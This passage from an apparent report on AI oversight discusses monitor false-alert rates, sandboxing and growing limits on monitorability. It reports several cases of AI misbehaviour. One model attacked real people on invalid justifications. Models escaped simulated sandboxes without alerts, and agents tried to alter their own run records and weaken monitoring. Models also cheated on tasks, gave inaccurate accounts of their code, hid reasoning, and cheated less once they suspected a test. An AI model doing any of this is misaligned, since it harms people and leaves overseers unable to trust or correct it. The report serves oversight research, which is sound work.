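9 / (9 + 3,000 × 0.10 + 6,990 × 0.01) = 9 / 379 ≈ 2.4%

If the agent does its exploring in a closed sandbox, where nobody needs to review each step, the 300 false alerts from exploration disappear:

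| | Exploration on the live system | Exploration in a sandbox, not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful steps caught | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts from exploration | 300 | 0 |
| Other false alerts | 70 | 70 |
| Total alerts | 379 | 79 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 2.4% | 11.4% |

At five minutes per alert, the reviewer's work falls from about 32 hours to less than 7. This matters because people pay less attention as false alarms accumulate, as happened with Claude Code's permission prompts. The monitor's g-mean² would rise only from 0.87 to 0.89, because it doesn't depend on how rare harmful steps are. Someone choosing a monitor for real use needs to know the expected number of alerts as well as the score.

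The example assumes that none of the harmful steps happen during the exploration. If 3 of the 9 caught steps had happened then, excluding the sandbox would leave 6 real alerts out of 76, or 8%. Those three steps would be harmless only if the sandbox were really closed, so the monitor should still watch the sandbox's boundary, including network connections and attempts to use outside files, even if it ignores what the agent does to the copy.

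When experiments must stay on the live system, the trace can help the monitor by showing what they are for. If reading it reduced false flags on exploration from 10% to 3%, 5.3% of the resulting 169 alerts would be real. Even if the monitor did as well on exploration as on everything else, the share of real alerts would rise only to 8.3%. Moving the experiments to a sandbox, when possible, helps more than either of these improvements.

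Repeated adjustment can also improve monitors. UK AISI revised a monitor that detects cheating several times to reduce false alarms. To estimate how much the monitor missed, UK AISI then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand. UK AISI treats the monitor's counts as a minimum for the amount of cheating. A monitor tuned to flag fewer harmless steps may also miss more harmful ones, so checking for missed cheating is as necessary as reducing false alarms.

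A stated purpose can also be wrong. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of the institute's security tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently gave invalid justifications for believing that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A monitor that accepted the model's reasoning would have classed the attack as a legitimate exercise, so a monitor has to compare the justification with the evidence the agent had seen.

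### Fewer steps to inspect

GPT-6 Astra's runs in ARC-AGI-3 suggested that agents that think more tend to act less. Acting less usually gives an agent fewer chances to break something, but it also leaves less for a monitor to inspect.

Suppose each exploratory step in a harmful plan has a 5% chance of triggering an alert, independently of the others. With 60 steps, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If the agent works out most of the plan beforehand and needs only 10 steps, the chance is about 40%. Real steps aren't independent, since a monitor that misses one may miss similar ones for the same reason, but taking fewer steps still generally lowers the chance of an alert.

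A monitor can learn almost as much from an agent's thoughts as from its actions if the agent writes those thoughts where the monitor can read them. For example, an agent that removes a date module after ten searches and a test run leaves a record of what it checked. A written argument that nothing loads the module would be almost as useful, because the monitor could notice that it leaves out scheduled jobs. If the agent reasons without writing anything, the monitor sees only the deletion and can't tell a careful decision from a guess.

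One remedy is to use more computing to get more visible reasoning. OpenAI found that a developer could replace a large model running at low reasoning effort with a smaller one running at higher effort, and get similar ability and better monitorability. OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax", and there may also be a small loss of ability. OpenAI trained each model once and tested the models on mathematics, science and programming, so the tax could be different for agents doing other work. A company may also be reluctant to accept the tax if a competitor doesn't. TNW (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" after the dispute over Astra's hidden reasoning.

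A monitor can also ask the agent about its work afterwards, for example whether it used a hint. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, follow-up questions made models easier to monitor, especially when they had done little reasoning the first time. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the models wrote before answering, rather than from the answers themselves. Follow-up questions require extra computing only when someone wants a closer look, but they can prevent harm only if the harness has not yet carried out the action.

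### The UK AI Security Institute's December findings

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of a May 2026 study, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases this finding on pre-release tests of models.

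Most published figures cover reasoning and actions separately. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated this difficulty as reassuring. The institute's tests measure what models can do when told to, and there are no figures for how often they do it unprompted.

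For actions, the institute had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor read only what they did. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. An unidentified newer model, codenamed DERWENT, reached 32%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped without an alert in about 16%. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

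That last result fits the idea that difficult behaviour is easier to detect because it leaves more evidence. The institute likewise thinks monitoring is still useful when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

凤凰网科技 also reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its earlier models, and that OpenAI found a marked drop for Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of its internal systems, but their reasoning in those cases was still transparent. Average monitorability can therefore fall while reasoning traces still reveal some of the most serious behaviour.

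### Models that suspect a test

Tests of monitors and of models both depend on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model can consider that it may be being tested without this changing what it does. Anthropic looked for this effect by having an investigator read the model's internal activations and a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. As cheema explains, a score of 6 or more requires the readings to connect the suspicion to a concrete choice, and the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 counts only those transcripts. The two figures come from different tests, but together they suggest that a model thinks about being tested much more often than the thought affects its choices.

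Changing what the model believes measures the effect more directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and used one sentence and one environment, so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on another task, whose exploitable flaws were accidental, so low rates of cheating in obvious tests are poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

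OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was reading it. Telling agents about a monitor can therefore leave it less to read, even if it also makes them behave better. Because announcing the monitor can change both the model's conduct and the monitor's accuracy, a developer needs to test under the same condition in which it will use the agent.

Comparing what a model says with what it did helps a monitor whether or not the model suspects it is being tested. In Fable 5.2's runs, the code used slightly different numbers from the model's descriptions of its solutions, and the differences were large enough to change what the solutions did. The descriptions looked honest, so when peralice first reviewed the runs, the automatic grader seemed to be raising false alarms about cheating.
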